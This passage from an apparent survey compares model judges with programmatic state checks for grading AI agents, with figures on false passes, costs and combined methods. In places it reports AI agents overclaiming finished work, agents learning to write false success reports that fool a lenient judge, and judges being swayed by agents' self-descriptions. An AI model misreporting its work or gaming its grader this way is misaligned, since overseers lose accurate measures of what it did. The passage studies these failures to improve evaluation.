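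In a later test, Mohammadi varied the evidence and the instructions separately. On the faults that don't change the reply, a judge that received every step reached a *D* of 1.00 when told to check the steps and 0.69 when told to assess only the reply. The judge told to assess only the reply caught every skipped check and wrong refund, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy. A judge told to check every step but shown only the reply stayed at about zero.

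A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also received the full trajectories and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It caught 99% of the faults and would look excellent in a test that reported only that figure, but its *D* was slightly below zero.

The results for the step-checking judges come from two small models, one support desk and artificial faults. Real mistakes may be harder to spot. When Qwen2.5 acted as the agent in 60 cases, a rule-based program found 13 faulty runs, all of which ended too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it caught 44 of the 50 artificial early stops in the same session.

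The experiment didn't include a stronger model, so it is unknown whether one would catch the invented promises. The reply-only judge, however, would get zero with any model.

### Agreement bias

A judge may approve a bad run even when it has all the evidence it needs. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this tendency *agreement bias* in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested judges on about 1,300 runs, in which a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent attempted tasks from VisualWebArena and UI-TARS-1.5 attempted tasks from OSWorld. The judges received the screenshots and actions from the whole run. Their verdicts were compared with those of each benchmark's own checks, after the VisualWebArena checks had been repaired.

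An agent asked to buy the cheapest product with a certain feature might search for the product and put the first result in the cart. Model judges often approved such runs and wrote reasoning to justify them, although the agent had never sorted by price or completed the purchase. When asked in advance what a good attempt should involve, the same models gave sensible answers, but they didn't apply those criteria when judging a plausible attempt.

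Andrade and colleagues split the judging into two steps. The model first receives the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt would look like. It then receives the full run along with its own description, and gives a verdict. Separating the steps is important because a model that writes the description and the verdict together tends to fit its standards to what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues had the same problem with rubrics while developing the Universal Verifier.

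The two-step method reduced false passes for every model they tested. The table shows five of them, with the result for ordinary judging before each arrow and for two-step judging after it:

| Judge | False-pass rate | Recall | Success rate overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66% → 49% | 96% → 90% | 41 → 29 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% → 35% | 96% → 92% | 37 → 17 points |
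| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 94% → 88% | 27 → 12 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 22% | 90% → 87% | 19 → 10 points |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 22% → 13% | 86% → 85% | 8 → 2 points |

Recall fell slightly, but not all of the additional false fails are mistakes by the judge. VisualWebArena's check passes an agent that buys the first search result if it happens to be the cheapest. The two-step judge may reject the same run because the agent never confirmed the price, and many people would agree with that verdict.

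A simpler remedy, taking the majority of eight verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, left its false-pass rate almost unchanged, at 52% instead of 53% on VisualWebArena and 38% instead of 37% on OSWorld. Voting helps when a judge is usually right, but on failed VisualWebArena runs this judge gave the right verdict only 48% of the time. Offering "partial success" as a third option, which counts as a failure, worked better. Without it, the false-pass rate on VisualWebArena was 64%.

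A less lenient judge also helped agents more, because a judge that approves a failed attempt doesn't send the agent back to work. When an ordinary judge could send a VisualWebArena agent back, the agent's success rate rose only from 45% to 46%. With two-step judging, which is less lenient, it rose to 54%.

Stronger models have less agreement bias, as the table shows, but they still have some. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 new human-labelled runs. Even the best judges accepted failed runs more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent declared the task complete. On the 284 hardest runs, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%. Human annotators had disagreed on most of these hard runs, so the figures overstate the problem in ordinary use.

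The bias can also reverse, as it did with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in Subramanian's test, so a developer who switches to a newer judge can't assume that it will still err towards approval.

A judge that can investigate for itself can still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that can inspect the agent's environment with tools. Each judge also received a "prescreening" cue that had no bearing on the right verdict. In 75% of the cases where the cue led Claude Opus 4.6 to a wrong verdict, the model had investigated and stated the correct conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the cue. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 67%. Lù and colleagues found that an agent's description of its own work can also sway a judge, even when the description is wrong.

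### Credit for evidence that never arrived

Sometimes a judge lacks evidence because of a fault in the software that prepares its input. Shi and colleagues gave a judge a financial memo that they knew to be perfect, and the judge gave it only 0.5. The software had extracted the memo's text and tables but left out its charts. Once they added a vision model to read the charts, the same memo scored 0.98.

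The judge marked the chart criteria as met although the charts were missing, and wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". The memo still lost half of its points, and Shi and colleagues don't explain where. The missing charts may have made other parts of the memo look incomplete, which would mean they led to unearned penalties as well as unearned credit.

Unearned credit is harder to notice because nobody investigates a criterion that a good memo passed, but it matters when the work is bad. With the charts visible, the judge detected an error in a leading model's memo, where one bar with the wrong sign showed a loss as a gain. The memo's score fell to 0.35.

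Model judges can approve an agent's answer even when nothing the agent saw supports it. Andrade and colleagues describe one such run. The Universal Verifier guards against this mistake by checking claims against selected screenshots, but this helps only if it receives the screenshots.

A stronger model can't read a chart that isn't in its input. It could mark the evidence as missing and withhold the points, but only if the scoring system allows that response. A test with a known good result, like Scale's memo, can reveal some of these gaps. Mutation testing, which here means putting a wrong figure in the memo, would be more direct, because a judge that can't see the chart would give the altered memo the same credit.

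### Detail lost when someone shortens the record

Long trajectories often reach a judge in shortened form. A tool may combine several operations into one, another agent may do part of the work out of sight, or the system may compress older history to save space. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested how this affects verdicts by taking 2,203 recorded cases from four benchmarks and hiding part of each record in one of these three ways, without changing what the agent had done.

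In cases that a judge had got right with the full record, hiding the steps inside a combined operation or a delegated part caused about 31% of the verdicts to become wrong or disappear. Hiding older history had this effect on about 20%. These averages cover seven models and four ways of judging.

A judge does less harm by withholding a verdict than by giving a wrong one. Judges that could answer "insufficient evidence" often did, and those answers account for more than half of the failures with combined operations and delegated work. Judges that had to decide immediately nearly always gave a verdict, but 13% to 17% of their previously correct verdicts became wrong.

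When some steps of a run were hidden, model judges erred mostly by passing bad runs. On two agent safety benchmarks, judges that decided immediately passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected when they could see every step. They rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had previously accepted.

Follow-up tests with two of the models show how much detail is needed:

| What the judge received after a failed verdict | Share of failures corrected |
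|---|---|
| The same shortened record again | 23–33% |
| The names and order of the hidden actions | 34–54% |
| The complete hidden steps | 74–83% |

Some of the failures were probably chance variation, since asking again was enough to correct them (first row). The last row is good evidence that missing detail caused most of the rest. Asking a judge to reconsider without new evidence did more harm than good. In the version with a second review, the review corrected 8.7% of wrong first verdicts but made 28.5% of correct ones wrong.

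The experiment withheld more information from the judge than many real summaries do. It replaced the hidden steps with a marker, whereas a summary such as NNetNav's would describe what changed on each page. But a written summary can also contain mistakes, which this experiment doesn't measure.

Newer models do better, though not on every benchmark. When judges had to decide immediately about runs with combined operations, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost fewer correct verdicts than Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the four benchmarks (11% against 23%, 17% against 39%, and 6% against 11%). On the fourth, it lost slightly more (18% against 17%).

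The comparison is very different when the judge may abstain. On AgentDojo, one of the two safety benchmarks, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 95% of its correct verdicts under that condition, while the older model lost 16%. Most of the newer model's losses were probably abstentions, which would be a reasonable response to a missing record. But those runs still need a score, so somebody would have to supply the missing steps or review them by hand.

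### Equivalent solutions

Model judges can be almost as literal as a string check, even though one reason to use them is to accept correct solutions that the task's author didn't foresee. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on websites that language models had built. One requirement was a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration". The page had a rating row that served the same purpose but used the word "Presentation". The instructions explicitly allowed different wording for equivalent features, and a human reviewer accepted the page. Both a language model and an agent that could use the page rejected it.

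In the main test, the judge compares 654 pairs of websites, choosing the better one in each pair or declaring a tie. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a human making the same comparisons. Misjudging equivalent features is only one cause of this gap. Judges also favoured a website because of its position. When the two websites were swapped, three judges kept the same preference in only 83% to 90% of cases.

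In a second test, of 502 cases, the judges had to decide whether a website could perform a particular function. Each was right in 75.1% of cases, but the kind of evidence they used affected their errors. GPT-4.1, which read the code, recognised 90% of the working functions, but 28% of the functions it approved didn't work. UI-TARS-1.5, which tried to use the websites, was wrong in only 18% of its approvals but recognised 70% of the working functions. It sometimes made a mistake in operating a page and concluded that the function didn't work.

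Model judges can also be too rigid when they grade written explanations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a contract and correctly identified an invalid clause about revenue targets. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control the targets, while the reason in the reference answer was that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

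In *WebDevJudge*, agreement in the paired test rose with model size, from 55% for a small Qwen model to about 70% for the best models, then levelled off. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the plateau may not hold for current ones. The contract example shows that the problem still existed in September 2026, but a single case doesn't show how common it is.

### Different verdicts on the same work

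A model judge can also give identical outputs different scores. Shi and colleagues ran their production judge on three copies of the same output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Their programmatic check scored all three the same.

Other judges are much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete runs eight times each. It decided whether the agent admitted that the work was incomplete, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were over the fine distinction between failing to mention that the work was incomplete and claiming to have finished.

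Small inconsistencies like these matter mainly for pass^k, because many of them cancel out in an average success rate. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), when judges of chatbot answers repeated an evaluation, 21.2% of the individual results changed, but the total score moved by only about one point.

Setting a model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time, doesn't guarantee identical results. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested this setting on law-exam essays. Claude 4.6 Opus gave the same marks in all three rounds, but marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied slightly. Verdicts can also change with the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with a newer version, the same model and prompt gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of 400 runs.

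Repeated voting can reduce random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which compares answers to ordinary prompts, reports that recovering a judge's usual preference with 95% probability took 11 votes on average. But the usual preference may be wrong. In Mohammadi's experiment, taking the majority of three verdicts tripled the judging time without a measurable improvement. All three verdicts were wrong on 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority vote missed.

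Some recent models are very stable, but these tests use different tasks and don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next. Stability doesn't indicate accuracy either. Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter judge was highly consistent because it flagged almost every run.

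## What each method costs and how far it scales

Making a judge more reliable usually takes extra model calls or human labels, while fixing a faulty state check takes expert time. Most of a state check's cost comes before the first run, but a judge adds a cost to every run, so which method is cheaper depends largely on how many times agents will attempt each task.

### A cost model

Suppose a benchmark has *T* tasks and agents attempt each one *n* times in total. With a fixed cost *F*, a cost per task *a* and a cost per run *r*, the total cost of scoring is

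*C* = *F* + *aT* + *rnT*.

For a state check, *F* is the cost of an environment that testers can reset and read. The cost per task covers writing the task and its check and repairing them later. The cost per run is close to zero because a program can compare two databases almost instantly.

For a judge, *F* covers designing it and collecting human labels to validate it. The cost per task is that of writing a rubric, if people have to write one, and the cost per run is the price of the model calls. Running the agent costs the same under both methods, so the cost model excludes it.

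With *s* for the state check and *j* for the judge, the two methods cost the same when the number of attempts per task is

*n** = [(*F*ₛ − *F*ⱼ)/*T* + *a*ₛ − *a*ⱼ] / (*r*ⱼ − *r*ₛ).

With enough runs, a state check is cheaper than a model judge. On a large benchmark the fixed costs hardly matter, so the comparison is mainly between the cost of writing one check and the cost of judging one run.

### What a judge costs per run

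Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared five judging systems on 100 recorded runs of a personal assistant. The assistant handled requests such as auditing the user's subscriptions. Each request had a rubric with an average of 26 criteria, and people had labelled every criterion as met or unmet. All five systems used the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

| System | Evidence it can inspect | Cost per run | F1 for unmet criteria |
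|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | Changes in the environment | $20.58 | 0.92 |
| Gandalf | Final state | $3.88 | 0.92 |
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | $2.98 | 0.96 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | $2.35 | 0.52 |
| Autorubric | The agent's reply | $0.76 | 0.65 |

The most expensive system costs 27 times as much as the cheapest, even though both use the same model. Sauron, which Sanayei and colleagues designed, saves money by retrieving small parts of the record and investigating related criteria together. It graded ten runs one after another in 17 minutes, while Gandalf took 71.

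Judging can be cheaper when programs decide part of the verdict. In the simulated shop that Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) built for *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, model calls for the judge and the simulated customer together cost $94 for 160 conversations, or $0.59 each.

All these prices are low compared with the cost of human review. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhuge and colleagues in which a judge that investigates a run as an agent would cut evaluation time from 86 hours to 2.

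### A worked break-even

The following example has 100 tasks and assumes that expert time costs $100 an hour. It combines published figures with assumptions, so it illustrates the method rather than predicting a real project's budget.

Rosset and colleagues spent about 120 hours (three weeks) of one expert's time designing the Universal Verifier. They also needed at least 352 human labels, one for each of 140 runs and two for each of another 106. *Counsel* reports 20 minutes per label for τ-bench, and at that pace the labelling takes 117 hours. Design and labelling together give a fixed cost of about $24,000. The example sets the judge's cost per task to zero because a model writes the rubrics, and it uses Sauron's figure of $2.98 for the cost per run.

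For the state check, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, estimate that writing one task by hand, with its starting state and check, takes an expert hours. The example assumes four hours, or $400, per task, plus 200 hours, or $20,000, for the environment. The break-even is then

*n** = [(20,000 − 24,000)/100 + 400] / 2.98 ≈ 121 attempts per task.

Measuring pass^8 takes eight attempts per task for each agent, so the state checks become cheaper with the sixteenth agent. A company that wants to test two or three agents would save money with the judge, while a public benchmark could easily pass the break-even. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

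| Change to the example | Break-even, attempts per task |
|---|---|
| None | 121 |
| The judge costs $20.58 per run | 17 |
| The judge costs $0.76 per run | 474 |
| The judge's price falls to a tenth | 1,208 |
| Each state check needs nine hours of repairs | 423 |
| People label 100 runs from every new agent | 50 |
| A model writes the state checks for $5 per task | State check cheaper from the start |

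Repairing OSWorld took an estimated nine hours per task, since about ten people working full-time for two months would put in roughly 3,200 hours, or nearly nine for each of its 369 tasks. Upkeep can therefore take more work than writing the checks. Initial testing also adds to the cost. Yao and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks more than 40 times.

If each new agent needs its own human labels, they can cost more than the judge's model calls. Labelling 100 runs takes about 33 hours and costs $3,333. Measuring one agent's pass^8 requires 800 runs, so the labels cost $4.17 per run, compared with $2.98 for the judge's model calls.

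The calculation also treats the two graders as equally accurate. With an F1 of 0.65, a judge like Autorubric is a poor replacement for a good state check, even at $0.76.

Falling model prices favour judges over handwritten state checks. The number of attempts per task at which a handwritten check becomes cheaper than a judge is inversely proportional to the judge's price, so if that price falls to a tenth, the number rises tenfold. But lower model prices also reduce the cost of generating state checks with a model, and they don't reduce the cost of human labels. Developers may also spend the savings on examining each run more thoroughly, so a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per verdict.

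### What each method can score

Comparing the methods' costs matters only when both are possible. Wang and colleagues point out that logins, rate limits and changing content prevent testers from setting up, inspecting or resetting the state of a live website. A model judge can still score a recording of the agent's run on such a site.

A tester can build a copy of the website instead. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to create 94 imitation web applications, each with an interface that lets a program load, read and reset its state. Many agents can use the same application at once without affecting one another's sessions. But the copies leave out login procedures, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures.

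An airline can read its own reservation database, which is closed to outside testers. But once its agent serves real customers, nobody has written a goal state for each request. A program can still check general rules, for example that no refund exceeds the price paid, but it cannot determine whether a customer wanted a refund or an exchange.

A judge can read the conversation and assess whether the agent did what the customer asked. At Sauron's price, a company with 100,000 conversations a month would pay $298,000 to judge them all, or $2,980 to judge a random 1%. A small sample can give a good estimate of how often a common failure occurs, but it would miss most individual failures.

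Open-ended documents usually need a judge for at least some criteria. A program can confirm that a spending report contains the right total, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the report explains the overspending well. Judging such documents can also take substantial work per task, because someone may have to write and check a long rubric.

State checks have an advantage when agents use different interfaces. Wei and colleagues used the same OpenComputer checks on 343 tasks to compare agents that work through the screen with one that works through the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen, in an average of 622 seconds, and 67.2% through the command line, in an average of 141 seconds. A judge that relies on screenshots would have little evidence about the command-line runs.

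### Generating state checks

The last row of the break-even table shows why researchers want models to write state checks. OpenComputer's 1,000 tasks have about 6,900 checks, which use roughly 580 endpoints across 33 applications. Many tasks can use the same endpoint, so much of the work is per application rather than per task.

OpenComputer's generator discards a proposed goal if the work would be too short or the input files too hard to create. The system also reviews each application's tasks by feature to find gaps and repetition.

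Generated checks still need testing on real runs, which is how OpenComputer's builders found the 76 faulty cases described earlier. The automated process fixed 47 of them in its first round, 15 in the second and 6 in the third.

CUA-Gym is a much larger collection, intended mainly for training. Wang and colleagues' paper counts 32,112 sets of a task, a starting environment and a check, while Wang and colleagues' project page gives 32,122. Two AI agents create each set:

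1. The *Generator* writes one script that creates the starting state and another that creates a solved state. The system runs them on separate virtual machines.
2. The *Discriminator* writes the check. It can read the task and inspect both states, but it has no access to the Generator's scripts or working files.
3. The system runs the check on both states. It accepts the set only if both scripts run without errors, the solved state scores 1, the starting state scores 0, and the check contains no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists.
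4. If any of these five conditions fails, the agents receive feedback and try again, for at most five rounds.

The second step keeps the solution script hidden from the agent that writes the check, because an agent that writes both tends to test whether its own procedure was followed. For example, if its script happened to name a chart "Sales1", its check might require that name, although the user only asked for a chart of sales. An agent that hasn't read the script has to rely more on the task, though it could still copy an accidental detail from the solved state.

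The sets that passed all five conditions then went through two filters. A panel of language models rejected about 3,100 for problems such as unclear instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the remaining tasks, and the system removed another 1,278 that were apparently impossible or too easy. Together the filters removed about 12% of the sets.

Requiring the starting state to score 0 prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing. But it also excludes tasks where doing nothing is right, such as refusing a forbidden refund, because the starting and solved states would be identical. Scoring these two states also doesn't show whether the check rejects a result that is almost right, and Shi and colleagues found that other generated verifiers can accept such results. Claude's trial runs help only with mistakes that Claude happens to make.

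Training results suggest the checks are useful. After training on about 10,900 of the sets, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and a model with 397 billion parameters improved from 62.2% to 72.6%. The gains on WebArena were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.0 points. Both benchmarks use their own checks, so the models didn't simply learn to exploit CUA-Gym's.

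Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde avoid most of the annotation by choosing the answer before the conversation. A program draws a target shopping cart from a catalogue of 10,000 products, and a language model plays a customer who wants those items. A program can then compare the final cart with the target exactly. Each new task takes very little work to create, but the method works only when a program can define the goal in advance, which is much easier for a cart than for a report.

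### Cheaper judges and automated design

One way to make judging cheaper is to train a small model for it. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to rate each step of a web agent's run. The model first writes a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it then estimates whether the agent has completed each item, and the score is

average over items of *P*(yes) + 0.5 × *P*(in progress).

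Kim and colleagues estimate that the smaller version costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. Training took only about 16 GPU-hours, but collecting the data took much more human work. Annotators wrote and performed 851 tasks and wrote code to check them, and project managers discarded 15% of the annotated data.

In a test on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o mini proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest rating:

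| Source of ratings | GPT-4o mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% | 39.4% |

A cheap, untrained judge made the stronger agent worse, so low price alone doesn't justify choosing a judge. Web-Shepherd helped both agents. The general-purpose models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better judges. The test measured how well a model guides an agent, rather than how accurately it would score finished runs.

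Designing a judge also takes time, which automation could reduce. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes extensive trials that led to a judge that assesses an entire desktop run, sometimes hundreds of steps long, in a single request. Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do this kind of design work for the Universal Verifier. They removed the verifier's roughly 2,000 lines of prompts and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write new ones. The agent could change the prompts and measure agreement with human labels, but it could keep a change only if the false-pass rate didn't increase.

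The agent finished in about a day, or 5% of the three weeks the expert took. The agent's version levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55, while the expert's reached about 0.70. Rosset and colleagues describe this as roughly 70% of expert quality, although the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%. The agent mostly made small, cautious edits and missed the structural changes that had helped the expert most. When it started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on the expert's best result.

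The agent kept the expert's 3,000 lines of code and was given the main design principles, so it did not design from scratch. It also used the same 140 labelled runs to choose its changes and measure the results, so the improvement may be smaller on new runs. A second agent checked for prompts that encoded specific test examples, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The experiment saved design time but still depended on human labels.

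### Choosing among several runs

A judge can also be useful when nobody needs an exact score. If an agent attempts a task several times and no check is available, a judge can pick the attempt most likely to be right. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this.

A judge that gives whole-number scores often gives two runs the same score, which happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. They average these scores over three criteria and eight repetitions, then use the averages to compare runs in pairs.

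Comparing every pair soon becomes expensive. With *N* runs, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 runs. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the runs in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours. They then compare all the runs with the *k* that did best, for a total of at most

*N* + *k*(*N* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2

comparisons. With *N* = 20 and *k* = 5, that is 105. On Terminal-Bench, this shorter procedure chose a successful run for 66.3% of tasks, compared with 67.4% when the judge compared every pair and 52.6% for an average single run.

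The main results show how much of the possible gain the judge achieved. The full gain would come from choosing a successful run whenever at least one attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | Average single run | Judge's choice | Best possible choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, 5 runs | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 3 runs | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

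On MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, the judge's choices raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. The gains are useful but modest. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 tasks, so the 3.4-point gain there is about three tasks. The SWE-bench runs came from three models. Always using the best one, Claude Opus 4.5, would have given 76.8%, which is 1.4 points less than using the judge.

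The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared Terminal-Bench runs by GPT-5.5, a newer and more expensive model. Choosing between runs can be easier than scoring them, because a judge that is equally lenient towards every run may still rank them correctly. But five runs form ten pairs, so judging every pair eight times on each of three criteria takes 240 evaluations. The method therefore makes most sense when a successful result is worth much more than the model calls cost.

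Like pass@k, the method makes sense only when the other attempts can be discarded, so it doesn't suit tasks like Kim and colleagues' example of booking a non-refundable flight eight times. In such cases, a judge has to assess actions before the agent takes them, or the agent has to practise in a copy of the environment.

### Why a false pass costs more in training

On a leaderboard of 100 tasks, one false pass raises an agent's score by one point, and testers can correct it later by rescoring the run. In reinforcement learning, the same error changes the agent, and correcting the score afterwards doesn't undo the training.

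Wang and colleagues' training method has the agent attempt each task several times and compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the group's average *μ*. With *σ* for the standard deviation, the training signal for an attempt is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*.

Suppose all eight attempts fail, but the grader passes one of them. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the false pass gets a signal of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. With correct grading, every reward would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group. Because of the error, the agent instead learns to repeat whatever produced the false pass, which can lead to more false passes in later rounds.

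If a grader wrongly fails one of eight successful attempts, that attempt gets an equally strong signal in the other direction, −2.65. The effect is usually more limited, because other correct solutions still earn rewards. But if the grader rejects every correct solution, the agent cannot learn the task at all.

False passes do more damage when real successes are rare. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench passed 89% of successful runs and 24% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, about 83% of the runs this judge passes are failures. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time, the share is 21%. A judge that is adequate for training a good agent may therefore be too inaccurate for training one that is just starting to learn.

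ZeroGUI, a 2025 project that trained agents with rewards from a model judge, found that false passes made training unstable, according to Wang and colleagues. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent can also learn to write convincing but false reports of success when the judge accepts its claims.

State checks reduce this risk, but agents can exploit loose ones too. CUA-Gym's checks also give the same reward to a careful edit and to a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state.

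## Methods that combine state checks with model judges

State checks and model judges can each provide evidence that the other lacks, so researchers have tried several ways of combining them. These methods differ mainly in whether the state check or the model judge determines the verdict.

### Giving the judge the state difference

An agent's false claim is easier to detect when the judge also receives a list of what changed in the database. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used this method in Agent World Model, a system that generates practice environments for training agents. It produced 1,000 environments, such as shops and travel services, each with its own database and tools. Scoring a run takes four steps:

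1. The system keeps a copy of the database from before the run.
2. After the run, a program written for the task compares the two versions and lists the changed records and the expected outcome.
3. GPT-5 receives this list, written criteria for success and failure, and the agent's trajectory.
4. It returns "completed" (worth 1), "partially completed" (0.1), "agent error" (0) or "environment error" (0).

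The judge makes the final decision because generated environments are often faulty. Two language models reviewed 100 of them, and one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. A program on its own could fail an agent because a faulty tool didn't save a record. The judge can allow for this, but only by marking the run as at least partially completed, because a run marked as an environment error also gets no reward.

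Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with rewards from a judge that read only the trajectory, from the program alone, or from the judge and program together. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that the training hadn't used. The scores are percentages, and those for τ²-bench are for single attempts at a corrected version of the tasks:

| Model size | Source of reward | BFCLv3 (calling functions) | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe (real-world tools) |
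|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | No extra training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| | Judge only | 51.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| | Program only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| | Both | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | No extra training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| | Judge only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| | Program only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| | Both | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14 billion | No extra training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
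| | Judge only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| | Program only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| | Both | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

The combined reward gave the best result in every comparison except one, which was a tie. For the largest model, training with only the judge or only the program lowered the τ²-bench score. The judge-only reward beat the program-only reward in six of the nine comparisons, although Wang and colleagues describe the judge-only reward as the weakest. The differences on MCP-Universe are too small to mean much, since one percentage point is about two tasks.

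Some of the gain may come from partial credit. The program-only reward was all-or-nothing, while the combined reward also gave 0.1 for partly finished work. Training with a program that gives partial credit would show how much the judge itself adds.

Wang and colleagues also had three models judge 100 trajectories five times each, using the program's output. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, extends Cohen's kappa to more than two verdicts per trajectory.

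| Judge | All five verdicts the same | Average agreement between two verdicts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 95.5% | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.3% | 88.1% | 0.73 |

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, and the test included no human labels. It also left out GPT-5, the judge used in training.

Judging cost only about $1.80 for each training step of up to 1,024 runs, or less than a fifth of a cent per run. The method's main weakness is that the judge can overrule the program when the program is right. Also, if the program checks the wrong table, the judge has little evidence besides the trajectory.

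### Letting the judge inspect the environment

A judge with tools can look for evidence that nobody selected in advance. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such judges on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks in web research, files, databases and office documents. For all but the research tasks, the system first replays the agent's actions in a fresh environment to recreate the final state. The judge can then open files, query tables or look at the screen before giving its verdict.

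Tools improved the average F1 score by about 13 points, from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. However, the published error rates imply that a judge that passed everything would score about 67%, because F1 does not count correctly rejected failures. Both models scored below that without tools and only moderately above it with them.

Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score as a judge by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on database tasks, probably because a list of clicks shows little about the finished slide, while a database command usually shows what it changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7% when it had tools.

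A judge can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. When DeepSeek judged without extended reasoning, it rarely chose the wrong tool. On every kind of task, more than three quarters of its mistakes came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from correct evidence.

In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each behind. The task's own check required every copy to be moved, although the agent's reading isn't absurd. The judge identified the remaining copies and considered this stricter reading, but passed the run anyway. In another case, the judge concluded that a required file didn't exist, but the run was recorded as a pass, possibly because the software read the wrong part of the judge's output.

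*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from inspecting the environment. It covers 24 runs in which agents produced spreadsheets, presentations and other documents for investment banking. Two bankers independently judged each of the 2,464 rubric items, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

Their own judge, Gandalf, is an agent that can open the files, run code on them and use the environment's tools. They compared it with AutoRubric, which reads the full trajectory but can't open the files. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the model for both judges, with costs for one pass over all 24 tasks in each set:

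| Tasks | AutoRubric: errors | Gandalf: errors | AutoRubric: cost | Gandalf: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 11.1% | 9.2% | $80.92 | $9.81 |
| Personal assistant | 7.6% | 5.3% | $1.43 | $7.68 |

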